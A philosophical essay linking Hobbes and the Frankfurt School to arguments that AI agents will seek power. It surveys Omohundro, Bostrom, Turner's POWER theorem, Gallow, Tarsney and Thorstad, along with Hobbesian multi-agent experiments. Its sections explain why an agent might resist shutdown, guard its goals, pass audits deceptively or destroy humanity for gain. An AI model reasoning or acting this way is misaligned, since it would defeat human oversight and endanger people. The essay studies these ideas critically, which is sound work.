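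Neumann went too far when he described the sovereign's power as one side of a bargain, which the sovereign forfeits if he fails to keep order. Jean points out that Hobbes's subjects make their covenant with one another, not with the sovereign. He receives his power as a gift, and the law of nature requires him to give his subjects no reasonable cause to regret it. This is a weaker constraint than a contract, but Neumann's main point does not depend on the mistake. Hobbes's state exists for the safety of the people, and its subjects never lose the right to defend their lives.

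Jean agrees with much of this but criticises Horkheimer and Adorno for lacking a political theory. She concludes that if human reason is merely instrumental, the state can only be a set of techniques that a minority uses to dominate. This does not follow, because people who reason only about how to stay alive can still want courts, equal laws and a ruler who protects them all, as Hobbes's people do. Whether the state serves domination also depends on whose preservation it protects and whether anyone is strong enough to ignore the rest.

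Horkheimer made some of the points this answer needs. He wrote in *The End of Reason* that humane standards restricted self-preservation when there were many firms and each needed agreements with the others, and that monopolies removed these restrictions. On this account, the concentration of power is a large part of the explanation for fascism. People reasoned about means and ends before and after monopoly, so that way of reasoning cannot by itself explain the change.

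### Whether the critique undermines itself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas is the best-known defender of the view that Horkheimer's critique of the 1940s is so total that it leaves reason no way to criticise society. If all reasoning is a tool of self-preservation, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and we should ask whom it helps to survive before we ask whether it is true. If some reasoning is an exception, the book needs to explain how to recognise it.

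Horkheimer and Adorno were aware of the difficulty. In the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they wrote that they had no doubt that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, and admitted that this was their *petitio principii*, an assumption of what they ought to prove. They meant their critique to prepare "a positive concept of enlightenment" that would free it from blind domination. Crane's *Rescue of the Enlightenment (October 1946)* presents later discussions between the two men, in which Horkheimer named the rescue of the enlightenment as their theme. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) likewise argues against reading the book as a wholesale rejection of rationality.

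These passages show what the authors intended, but that doesn't answer Habermas. A better reply is that their central criticism requires only the ability to fit means to ends. If people want to live for the sake of the things they care about, but sacrifice all of those things to stay alive, their means defeats their end. Similarly, a bookkeeper needs only ordinary arithmetic to show that a firm is spending more on guards than its goods are worth. People can therefore use instrumental reason to detect at least one of its own failures without appealing to any higher authority.

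But this reply to Habermas does not tell people what to live for. For that, Horkheimer needed some reasoning about ends. In *The End of Reason* he also described reason as the "faculty of calling things by their name", with which people can recognise and denounce injustice. He did not explain how this faculty escapes the forces that, on his account, have reduced the rest of reason to a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds only traces of hope in his later pages, in modern art, nonconformity and shared suffering. So Habermas was wrong if he meant that the critique refutes itself, but right that Horkheimer had not justified the positive part of his account.

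### Why this is a diagnosis

Horkheimer's conclusion describes what will probably happen to people who have lost confidence in objective reason, live in a competitive society and can no longer rely on secure property. He does not extend it to all people, since each of these conditions has a history and he would expect a different result under different conditions.

Parts of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* sound more general. Horkheimer and Adorno find the bourgeois self already in Odysseus, long before capitalism, and they speak of all Western civilisation. Abromeit, in *Genealogia e historicismo crítico*, argues that the book contains two conflicting concepts of enlightenment: a confused form of self-preservation that has existed since the dawn of Western civilisation, and a set of critical, anti-authoritarian ideals expressed most radically in France. Under the first concept, the 1930s thesis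 about bourgeois society has grown to cover nearly three thousand years, though still only one civilisation, and it has become harder to say what would count against it.

Horkheimer and Adorno also denied that the outcome was inevitable. They called the logical necessity of the process "not conclusive", partly because rulers cannot keep others from learning to use the instruments of power, such as language, weapons and machines. *The End of Reason* closes with a choice between barbarism and freedom, which would make no sense if reasoning about means always led to barbarism.

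Horkheimer and Adorno made forecasts about society in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. In the preface to the 1969 edition, they wrote that events had interrupted but not ended the development towards total integration that they had identified. They also wrote that they no longer stood by everything in the book, because they held that truth has a "temporal core" and is not separate from history. Schmidt (1998), in *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*, accordingly sees difficulties in reading a work of social criticism from 1947 as a commentary on the present.

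A prediction about every rational agent would also have to start from a definition of rationality, presumably skill at fitting means to ends. Horkheimer objected that people had come to accept this definition as complete. His account also might not apply to the agent at all. Omohundro's robot has the fixed final goal of playing chess, so it never has to pursue self-preservation for lack of another goal, and its survival serves that goal as long as it can play.

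## How AI writers derive power-seeking from almost any goal

Horkheimer thought that people fell back on self-preservation once they stopped believing that reason could recommend any other end. The agent in the AI argument already has another end, such as playing chess, curing a disease or making paperclips. AI writers argue that almost any such end would give the agent reasons to survive and gather resources.

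### From consistent preferences to common means

Omohundro began with the consistency of a system's preferences. A machine that trades stamps might prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. If it holds the green stamp, it will pay a penny to exchange it for the blue, another to exchange the blue for the red, and a third to exchange the red for the green. It then has the stamp it started with and three fewer pennies. Omohundro expected advanced systems to remove such inconsistencies from themselves, because the inconsistencies waste resources that a system could use for its goals.

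He relied on John von Neumann's theory of utility to describe an agent without these inconsistencies. If an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For a machine that values every paperclip equally, a 50% chance of ten paperclips is worth the same as a certainty of five.

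The theory doesn't restrict what an agent may value, so it suits an argument about unknown goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) summarise Omohundro's next step in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Like the chess-playing robot, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has reason to protect itself. It also has reason to protect its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if that goal changed.

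The threat of exploitation may not be enough to make real agents consistent. Bostrom, discussing a similar argument about beliefs, points out that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but he doubts that training must produce such agents. The rest of the argument needs only an agent that has some goal for the future and is fairly good at finding means to it.

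Bostrom claims that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the later dispute is about this inference, because something worth having may take more effort to get than it is worth.

His list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He noted exceptions to several of these. An agent that can copy itself as software may not care what happens to any particular machine, so he thought that keeping its goals is more fundamental for such an agent than surviving. But an agent might deliberately change its goals so that others who can inspect them will trust it. Greater intelligence is not always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt,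 for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

### Why acquisition might never stop

Bostrom argues that we should not expect a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to be content with modest resources, even if it had no rivals. He observes that people gather wealth beyond their basic needs largely for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence, but a superintelligence would have other uses for resources. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any goal, and it could always build more backups and stronger defences. Expansion would also become much easier, because one successful self-reproducing spacecraft would be enough to start colonising much of the observable universe.

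He thinks that even an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100 and each check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so an agent with nothing more useful to do would keep checking.

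The household stopped at four stores of food because each store took about as much work as the one before but added less security. Bostrom's agent also benefits less from each addition to its security, but it continues because each addition takes correspondingly less effort, or because the effort uses up nothing it cares about. Bostrom accepts that an agent that can't acquire resources easily may often do better to stop. He also admits that powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. Rivalry doesn't drive acquisition in his account, since his clearest case is an agent with no serious rivals.

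Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proved a version of the claim about resources. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent can use resources from one region to act in another. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to make it. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

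They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. People live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way, while another region reads 0000. An agent indifferent to the people's region burns all four of its bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. An agent that values 1s equally in both regions burns or flips each 0 in the people's region. In both cases, the people lose the pattern they wanted.

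The agent in the model takes resources from every region where it would gain more than it uses to get them, however rich the other regions are. This answers people who think a powerful machine would leave us alone because there is so much matter elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the Earth would offer a net gain, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living things.

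But nobody in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe fights back, and the agent knows exactly what each of its actions will do. They say that trading with people might be the easiest way to obtain resources, unless the machine were much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Tarsney objects that a theorem with such specific assumptions about the environment gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. The theorem is most relevant to an agent already too strong for anyone to resist, and it doesn't explain how an agent becomes that strong.

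### Measuring power by what an agent could achieve

Resources are only one kind of power. Carlsmith and the philosopher Adam Bales use "power" for roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, whereas Hobbes defined a person's power in terms of a good that person wants. Carlsmith says power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks some definitions make this claim true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then it is useful to have. But the ability to dance the Macarena is also useful if it requires no sacrifice, and nobody concludes from this that robots will probably dance it.

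To make predictions, we need a measure of power that we can apply without knowing the agent's goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed one, and the final version of their work came out in 2021. They describe the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. They define the power of a state as

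POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the state whose power we want to measure.
- *R* is a reward function, which represents a goal by giving every state a number. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the future counts. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much.
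- *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total of these discounted rewards that the agent can get by starting from *s* and acting as well as possible for the goal *R*.
- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which describes the goals the agent might have.

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total to the scale of a single reward. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent could get from a state, across all the goals it might have. Earlier steps count for more in this average.

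Suppose that the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward for a state, 1/2. If the agent can instead go to either of two states and remain there, it will choose the better one, and its POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the higher reward. With three states the figure is 3/4, and with four it is 4/5, so each added option increases POWER by less than the one before.

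A slightly larger example shows how this measure can be used to predict behaviour. Suppose an agent cares only about which of four outcomes it ends up with. It gets the first if it lets its operators shut it down, and it can choose any of the other three if it keeps running. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best for its goal, avoiding shutdown is optimal for three quarters of goals. This holds even if the agent does not value its own existence, because the outcome it wants is probably one that it can reach only by running.

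Turner and colleagues generalised this reasoning without assuming that all goals are equally likely. If a goal ranks the four outcomes without ties, its values can be rearranged among them in 24 ways, and continuing to run is best in 18 of those arrangements. They proved that whenever one choice offers a copy of every option that another offers, and perhaps more, at least as many arrangements favour the first choice as the second. This is what they mean by saying that optimal behaviour "tends" to seek power.

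### What the count leaves out

The figure of three quarters assumes that the agent is equally likely to value each of the four outcomes most. If training makes it 70 per cent likely that the agent values the shutdown outcome most, and 10 per cent likely for each of the others, there is only a 30 per cent chance that running is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER also depends on how likely each goal is. If the agent's only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the maximum POWER.

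The figure also ignores anything the agent loses by resisting shutdown. Suppose that the values of the four outcomes are again independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but that resisting reduces the value the agent gets by 0.25. Resistance is then worthwhile for about 50 per cent of goals, down from 75. If the loss is 0.5, the share falls to about 27 per cent. So the difficulty of resisting may matter as much to our prediction as the number of options.

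Thorstad argues that we learn little about a trained agent by counting rearranged goals. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A possible person with those two numbers swapped would rob her, but that doesn't make Thorstad's honesty a matter of luck. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. The same may be true of an AI system that has learned its values from fairly good, though imperfect, training.

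He also shows that redescribing the options can reverse the prediction. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. In the example with four outcomes, we could divide the shutdown outcome into nine, according to which sheep the agent counts. Only three of the twelve outcomes would then require the agent to keep running, so running would be optimal for only a quarter of goals. If counting outcomes is a good way to predict behaviour, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But counting is a poor way to predict behaviour if a sensible agent would see the nine outcomes as much the same.

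This is a serious objection to treating the proportion of goals as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that an agent often cannot achieve its goal after shutdown. A machine that wants to play chess has reason to keep running because it can't play chess in Dreamland, no matter how many sheep are there. But we can only say this if we know something about the machine's goal.

### Which choices random goals favour

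Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its goal. He imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome over another. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one makes her rich and the other poor, because she might want the consequences of poverty. When she has more than two acts to choose from, or makes a series of decisions, he finds three biases.

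Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act has only one possible outcome, she may love or hate it. If an act has many possible outcomes, its value to her is usually closer to the average. Acts with only one possible outcome are therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, in order from the act that leaves the least to chance to the act that leaves the most. He sees no reason why gathering resources or improving one's intelligence should make the future more certain, and a newly improved mind may be harder to predict.

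She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her desires, she will take whichever prize she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will take the first prize regardless. Keeping her desires therefore gives her the better of two outcomes by her present standards, rather than a single fixed outcome. If her desires are random and nothing else distinguishes the cases, she keeps them two times in three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list.

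Finally, Sia favours choices that allow her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of the many on later days, she will probably wait, since the prize she likes best is probably still to come. The reasoning is the same as in the example with four outcomes. But Gallow denies that this preference amounts to a desire for survival or power. He imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires who sticks to a plan will probably choose roulette.

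The roulette result seems strange because it relies on an agent that might care about anything, including how many times it has pulled a trigger. Gallow defends this assumption by saying that real agents can care about how they spend their time as well as the outcome. A machine that values calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to stop to convert humanity into computers. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources.

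Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion partly because he lets different routes lead to the same outcome. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the various outcomes. A living agent can usually do nothing, with about the same result as if it were dead, and it also has other options, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. This argument fails if Sia cares whether she is alive while doing nothing, because the two results are then different. Which assumption is better depends on whether designers build systems that care mainly about results or also about how those results are achieved.

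### Why options cannot always be ranked by power

Tarsney tested four ways of ranking situations by power. In the simplest, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it allows everything the other does and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation. If that situation lets the agent get more of anything it might want, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney also compared ranges of options by size when they contain different outcomes. The result is weaker, and in one version the agent may be no more likely to choose the larger range.

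These comparisons leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking can work. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of influence. It can veto one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, or promote one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each kind of influence for two agents. The easy-to-please agent considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless, while the hard-to-please agent considers one perfect and three worthless.

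| | Veto one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants a veto, while one that is hard to please wants to be able to promote its favourite outcome. Neither kind of influence is simply more power than the other. To predict which one an agent will seek, we need to know what sort of goals it is likely to have, though not the exact goal.

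The difficulty matters less for agents that could obtain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no situation is better for it than having absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. So instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of controlling almost everything. In a world of many competing parties like our own, pursuing power is risky and requires people to give up other things they want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for prediction in such a world.

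One person's absolute power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that each would accept any suggestion from the others. Each of them has the power to decide what the group eats. But when people want different things and will not give way, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. An argument that AI systems would seek power over us has to include this conflict as well as the usefulness of power.

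### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. The weakest is that some things would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. But the argument for catastrophe requires that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. The second claim can be true without the third, just as most people pursue money but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about the value of having options, but offer only a conjecture about agents that accumulate resources at the expense of others.

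Writers often support the strongest claim by arguing that designers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens to some extent. Before 2025, researchers had described a system that learned to put a bucket over its head so that it would not see unwatered tomatoes, and another that collected keys instead of opening the chests it was meant to open. But he thinks such mistakes are far too minor to support the claim. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would also have the wrong goals, but nobody would fear it. For the argument to work, a system must care so little about human beings, or so much about something else, that it would accept our permanent loss of control to achieve its goals.

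He adds that these examples come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes one, but weaker evidence about how a system will act on a long task, where it has to notice for itself that a plan has become terrible.

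Even if Thorstad is right that the leading defences fall short, the strongest claim could still be true. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be alarming. But that figure would have to be based on evidence about how such agents acquire their goals and what they would lose by seeking power, not on the number of possible goals.

Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) answers part of this criticism by narrowing the claim to systems that meet three kinds of condition. The system must be an agent that makes plans and acts on them. It must be motivated by the consequences of its actions, over a long enough period for power to be useful. And its incentives must favour seeking power over its other options, given its chances of success, what it could get by behaving well and any reluctance to break rules.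 On this account, almost any goal might give an agent some reason to seek power, but only some combinations of goals and circumstances would lead it to do so.

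## Where AI writers use Hobbes, and for what purpose

Writers on AI power-seeking usually credit the idea to one another. Turner and colleagues credit Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also mention an older example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who imagined a machine turning the whole planet into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture. Bostrom credits Omohundro, who relied on von Neumann. None of these credits goes to Hobbes, though some of these writers may still have had *Leviathan* in mind.

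These writers also had a reason to avoid Hobbes. Turner and colleagues were partly answering critics who suspected that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human. They replied that the tendency to seek power follows from the structure of an agent's choices. Quoting Hobbes on the restless desires of all mankind would have helped the critics. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". The change would leave his argument the same but remind fewer readers of Hobbes.

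Other writers on AI cite Hobbes, often for something other than his argument about power. He wrote that reasoning is only adding and subtracting, and in 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland credited him with "prophetically launching Artificial Intelligence". Several later writers have used his account of human nature, the state of nature or the sovereign.

### Hobbes's human nature in a learning machine

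In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard bachelor's thesis in computer science and government, Long (2019) argues that Hobbes's account of human nature fits reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Long attributes six propositions to Hobbes and finds a parallel for each in these agents.

| Hobbes's view, according to Long | Long's parallel in AI agents |
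|---|---|
| Only matter and motion exist | An agent's thinking is computation |
| Material causes determine every action | A program and its inputs determine what it does, apart from some random exploration |
| Nature sets no moral limits on what people do to preserve themselves | An agent has no conscience |
| People reason in their own interest | An agent maximises its own reward |
| People are fundamentally separate individuals | An agent has no family or natural loyalties |
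| People are roughly equal in ability | Agents can be copies of one program |

Long presents these parallels as evidence that Hobbes's political remedy should work for machines. But several of them depend on the designer's choices. A programmer can reward an agent for the whole group's success, or build one agent much stronger than the rest. The propositions fit the agents in Long's experiment largely because he built the agents that way. He also admits that vainglory, courage and other passions have no obvious place in such a program.

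Long quotes Hobbes's sentence about "power after power". He uses it to explain why power matters to people whose desires cause all their actions, and then compares minds with computers. He does not argue that a learning agent will gather power without end. Other writers on AI may have quoted the sentence too, but quoting it does not by itself make Hobbes's argument part of theirs.

### The Civilization Game

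Long invented the Civilization Game to test Hobbes's remedy. In the main experiment, four players start at the corners of a board of 16 squares and take turns moving. Each player claims the squares it passes through as territory. On its turn, a player receives one point for every square it holds and ten more if it enters another player's territory, but it loses 25 if anyone has invaded it since its last turn. Each invasion therefore lowers the players' combined score by 15 points, not counting the square that changes hands.

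Each agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation, and corrects the table as it plays. Long added three mechanisms to this method, which is called Q-learning:

- Every agent also learns from the other agents' moves, as if it had been in their place.
- The agents regularly vote on whether to defer to a sovereign, and a majority binds them all.
- If the vote succeeds, every agent receives a bonus. If it fails, those who voted to defer lose points.

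Long compared these agents with ordinary Q-learners over 250,000 steps, in three runs. The ordinary learners' combined score improved slowly and erratically. The agents with the three additions soon reached a consistently high score, and their invasions fell to zero.

This was a large improvement, but Long tested the three additions together, so it is unclear how much the sovereign contributed. The ordinary learners could also vote to defer, and the bonus counted towards their scores, although Long's program did not let them learn from it. He left separate tests of the mechanisms to future work.

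Long's sovereign also does little of what Hobbes wanted a sovereign to do. Hobbes's sovereign keeps people at peace by making them afraid to break their agreements. Long's sovereign is a rule of the game rather than a player, and it never punishes an invader. After a successful vote, the agents stay where they are because the program allows them no other move. The agents learned to vote for peace, but Long did not test whether fear of punishment would have made them keep it.

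Long then paired peaceful and invading agents in different combinations to see what kind of game they were playing. In one run, agents earned 0.459 points each per step when both were peaceful and 0.455 when both were invaders. In a mixed pair, the peaceful agent earned 0.426 and the invader 0.446. Each agent therefore did best by matching the other, so to choose peace it needed confidence that the other would be peaceful too. About two thirds of the 15 runs followed this pattern. In the rest, an agent could gain by invading a peaceful partner, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

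What a sovereign has to do depends on which game people are in. Michael Moehler, a philosopher whom Long follows, thinks Hobbes's sovereign needs only to assure people that others will keep the peace. This assurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who is sure of the others' good behaviour still gains by exploiting it. Long's results don't settle which game Hobbes had in mind, since changing the rewards for invasion can turn one game into the other.

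### Nine language models and a ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead of simple learners, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, playing nine agents. Each agent starts with ten units of land and two of food, and eats one unit of food a day. Every day it can farm, rob, trade or give something away. An agent facing a robber can resist or concede. If it concedes, the robber becomes its superior and may take its goods, but is expected to protect it from others.

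In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. In one run, this took 21 days. Dai and colleagues averaged the agents' behaviour before and after this point over 85 runs, including some with different settings.

| Share of all actions | Before one ruler | Under one ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies attempted | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
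| Trades offered | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The rules of the simulation account for much of this apparent match with Hobbes's prediction. Submission is permanent, and when a superior submits to another agent, its followers go with it. The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise, and eight submissions are enough to leave one ruler. Subordinates also cannot refuse when their superior robs them, so resistance was bound to become rarer. The trade figures are weaker evidence of peace than they look. Agents accepted about a third of offers before they had a ruler and only about 30 per cent afterwards, so there is no sign that they became more willing to trust one another.

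The agents still had to choose to concede, and Dai and colleagues had instructed them to be cautious because the choice was permanent. They submitted one at a time to whoever threatened them, whereas Long's agents held a vote. Hobbes allowed both routes, and thought the sovereign of a commonwealth by acquisition, his name for the first, had the same rights as one set up by agreement. But Hobbes's subjects may always resist someone who comes to kill them, and Dai's agents have no comparable right against their ruler.

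Scarcity explains the early violence less well than Dai and colleagues suggest. Ten units of land yield an average of five units of food a day, five times what an agent needs, so an agent that farmed every day would usually have plenty.

Dai and colleagues also wrote other motives to rob into the agents' instructions. They told the agents to distrust strangers and said that robbery could raise their social position while farming could not. Some instructions ranked glory above self-preservation. Others described the "pleasures of the mind" as reflecting on one's ability to secure future goods, which meant mainly status. That ability comes close to Hobbes's definition of power, but here the instructions supply the desire for it. The simulation therefore does not test Hobbes's argument that people who only want to keep a moderate living will come to seek more.

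When Dai and colleagues limited the agents' memory to one day, the agents took over 90 days on average to settle on a ruler. Changing the numbers for aggressiveness and covetousness made little difference, so the model may have made little use of them. In another test, the researchers restricted the model to its most probable answers, which they had tried to make the most rational ones, and the agents did nothing but rob and resist. This result seems to count against Hobbes's view that reason leads people towards peace, although a language model's most probable answer need not be the most rational one.

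They accept several of these limits and call the result "structurally Hobbesian" rather than a reconstruction of human psychology. Some runs also ended early because the agents' memories no longer fit into the prompt. The model had probably learned from many accounts of *Leviathan*, and may have been reproducing the story from those accounts.

### Hobbes in proposals for governing AI agents

Both experiments are early work with a handful of agents. Some writers in 2026 instead use Hobbes for ideas about how to govern AI agents. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a constitution for an economy of AI agents and quotes his remark that covenants without the sword are only words. To provide "the sword without the sovereign", it proposes smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that carry out an agreement automatically.

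Smart contracts would suit agreements whose terms a program can check, such as a payment due when a file arrives. But Hobbes also wanted a sovereign to settle disagreements about what the rules mean and whether someone has broken them. In *AgentCity*, human adjudicators set the constitutional rules, so people still do part of the sovereign's work, though Hobbes would have asked who decides when the adjudicators disagree.

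Other writers use the state of nature to describe a lack of information. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), it is a condition in which nobody can predict what is going on in other people's minds. Rational people fight because they cannot predict each other, and they transfer their rights to a sovereign to escape the uncertainty. This reading captures what Hobbes meant by diffidence. It would also explain the conflict in most of Long's runs, where agents did best by matching each other. But in a prisoner's dilemma, two agents could predict each other perfectly and still fight.

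*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Pierucci et al., 2026) uses a less familiar idea from *Leviathan*, the "kingdom of darkness", which was Hobbes's phrase for a confederacy of deceivers who spread false doctrines to gain dominion over others. Pierucci and colleagues apply it to AI agents that have their own objectives, tend to override constraints and can form coalitions. Such agents could obey selectively and learn to pass audits, so giving them good principles would not be enough. The paper calls for enforceable rules that set out what agents may do and the penalties for violations.

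This brings Hobbes close to the argument that AI systems will seek power, since agents with many different goals might find it useful to override constraints. But this account uses Hobbes to name the danger and explains it by the agents' objectives and abilities. The blog post *Lev-AI-athan* also applies Hobbes to order among machines. It presents his picture of the sovereign as an "artificial man" as an old idea for a society with highly capable AI.

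### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a conflict between humans and AI systems that looks much like Hobbes's state of nature. They consider systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. Today's law treats such a system as its company's property. If the system shares only 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company has reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act against it.

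Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other, although both would prefer peace. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would achieve little, because it already expects people to turn it off. People's promise not to turn it off would also be unreliable, because they might break it as AI systems became more capable.

They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But the two sides could make many smaller bargains, in which people might, for example, offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. As long as each side expects to gain from future bargains, it has a reason not to destroy the other.

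Suppose an AI could win 60 units of value by destroying humanity, or earn 10 a year by trading with us. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that trade will end, trade will last 20 years on average and bring in 200 units, so peace is far better for the AI. But if human work loses most of its value and trade brings in only 2 units a year, the total is 40, and the AI does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could stay worthwhile for a long time, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to people. But they admit that catastrophic conflict could still occur in many ways.

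Salib and Goldstein introduce this model with game theory and the example of trading nations, without appealing to Hobbes, so it only resembles his. Hobbes thought that people need a common power before they can rely on contracts, whereas Salib and Goldstein need courts to enforce the small bargains but rely on the profits of trade to prevent the larger war. If an AI became too strong for any court, only those profits would restrain it. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", in which people provide AI agents with energy and microchips and both sides profit from peace. This also sounds like Hobbes, but the idea of a social contract has many other sources.

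### AI systems compared with states

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has offered two explanations of power-seeking that resemble different parts of the debate about Hobbes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, suggests that an AI might come to want power for its own sake. If gaining power repeatedly helps it earn reward during training, it may start to value power itself, as many influential people do. Such an AI would be closer to the banker Jacob Fugger, who refused to retire, than to Hobbes's person of moderate desires.

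The other explanation comes from structural realism, a theory of international relations which holds that states seek power because of their situation rather than their rulers' characters. No authority above states can protect them, and none of them can be sure what the others intend, so each has to look after its own survival, even if it would prefer to live in peace. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, argues that AI systems could face the same pressure if no higher authority protected them.

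This reasoning is much closer to Hobbes than Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are, because it depends on rivals. It resembles chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where sovereigns watch each other like gladiators. The resemblance doesn't show that a writer drew on Hobbes, since a writer can learn this reasoning from modern theorists of international relations without reading him.

The comparison with states also fits some AI systems better than others. A state has no superior that can switch it off, but a company can shut down an AI system that runs on its computers. The company has authority over the system but may not protect it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the company is the main threat to the system's survival, so a stronger ruler would not remove the AI's reason to resist unless that ruler also protected it from the company.

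## Whether the arguments share premises and a line of descent

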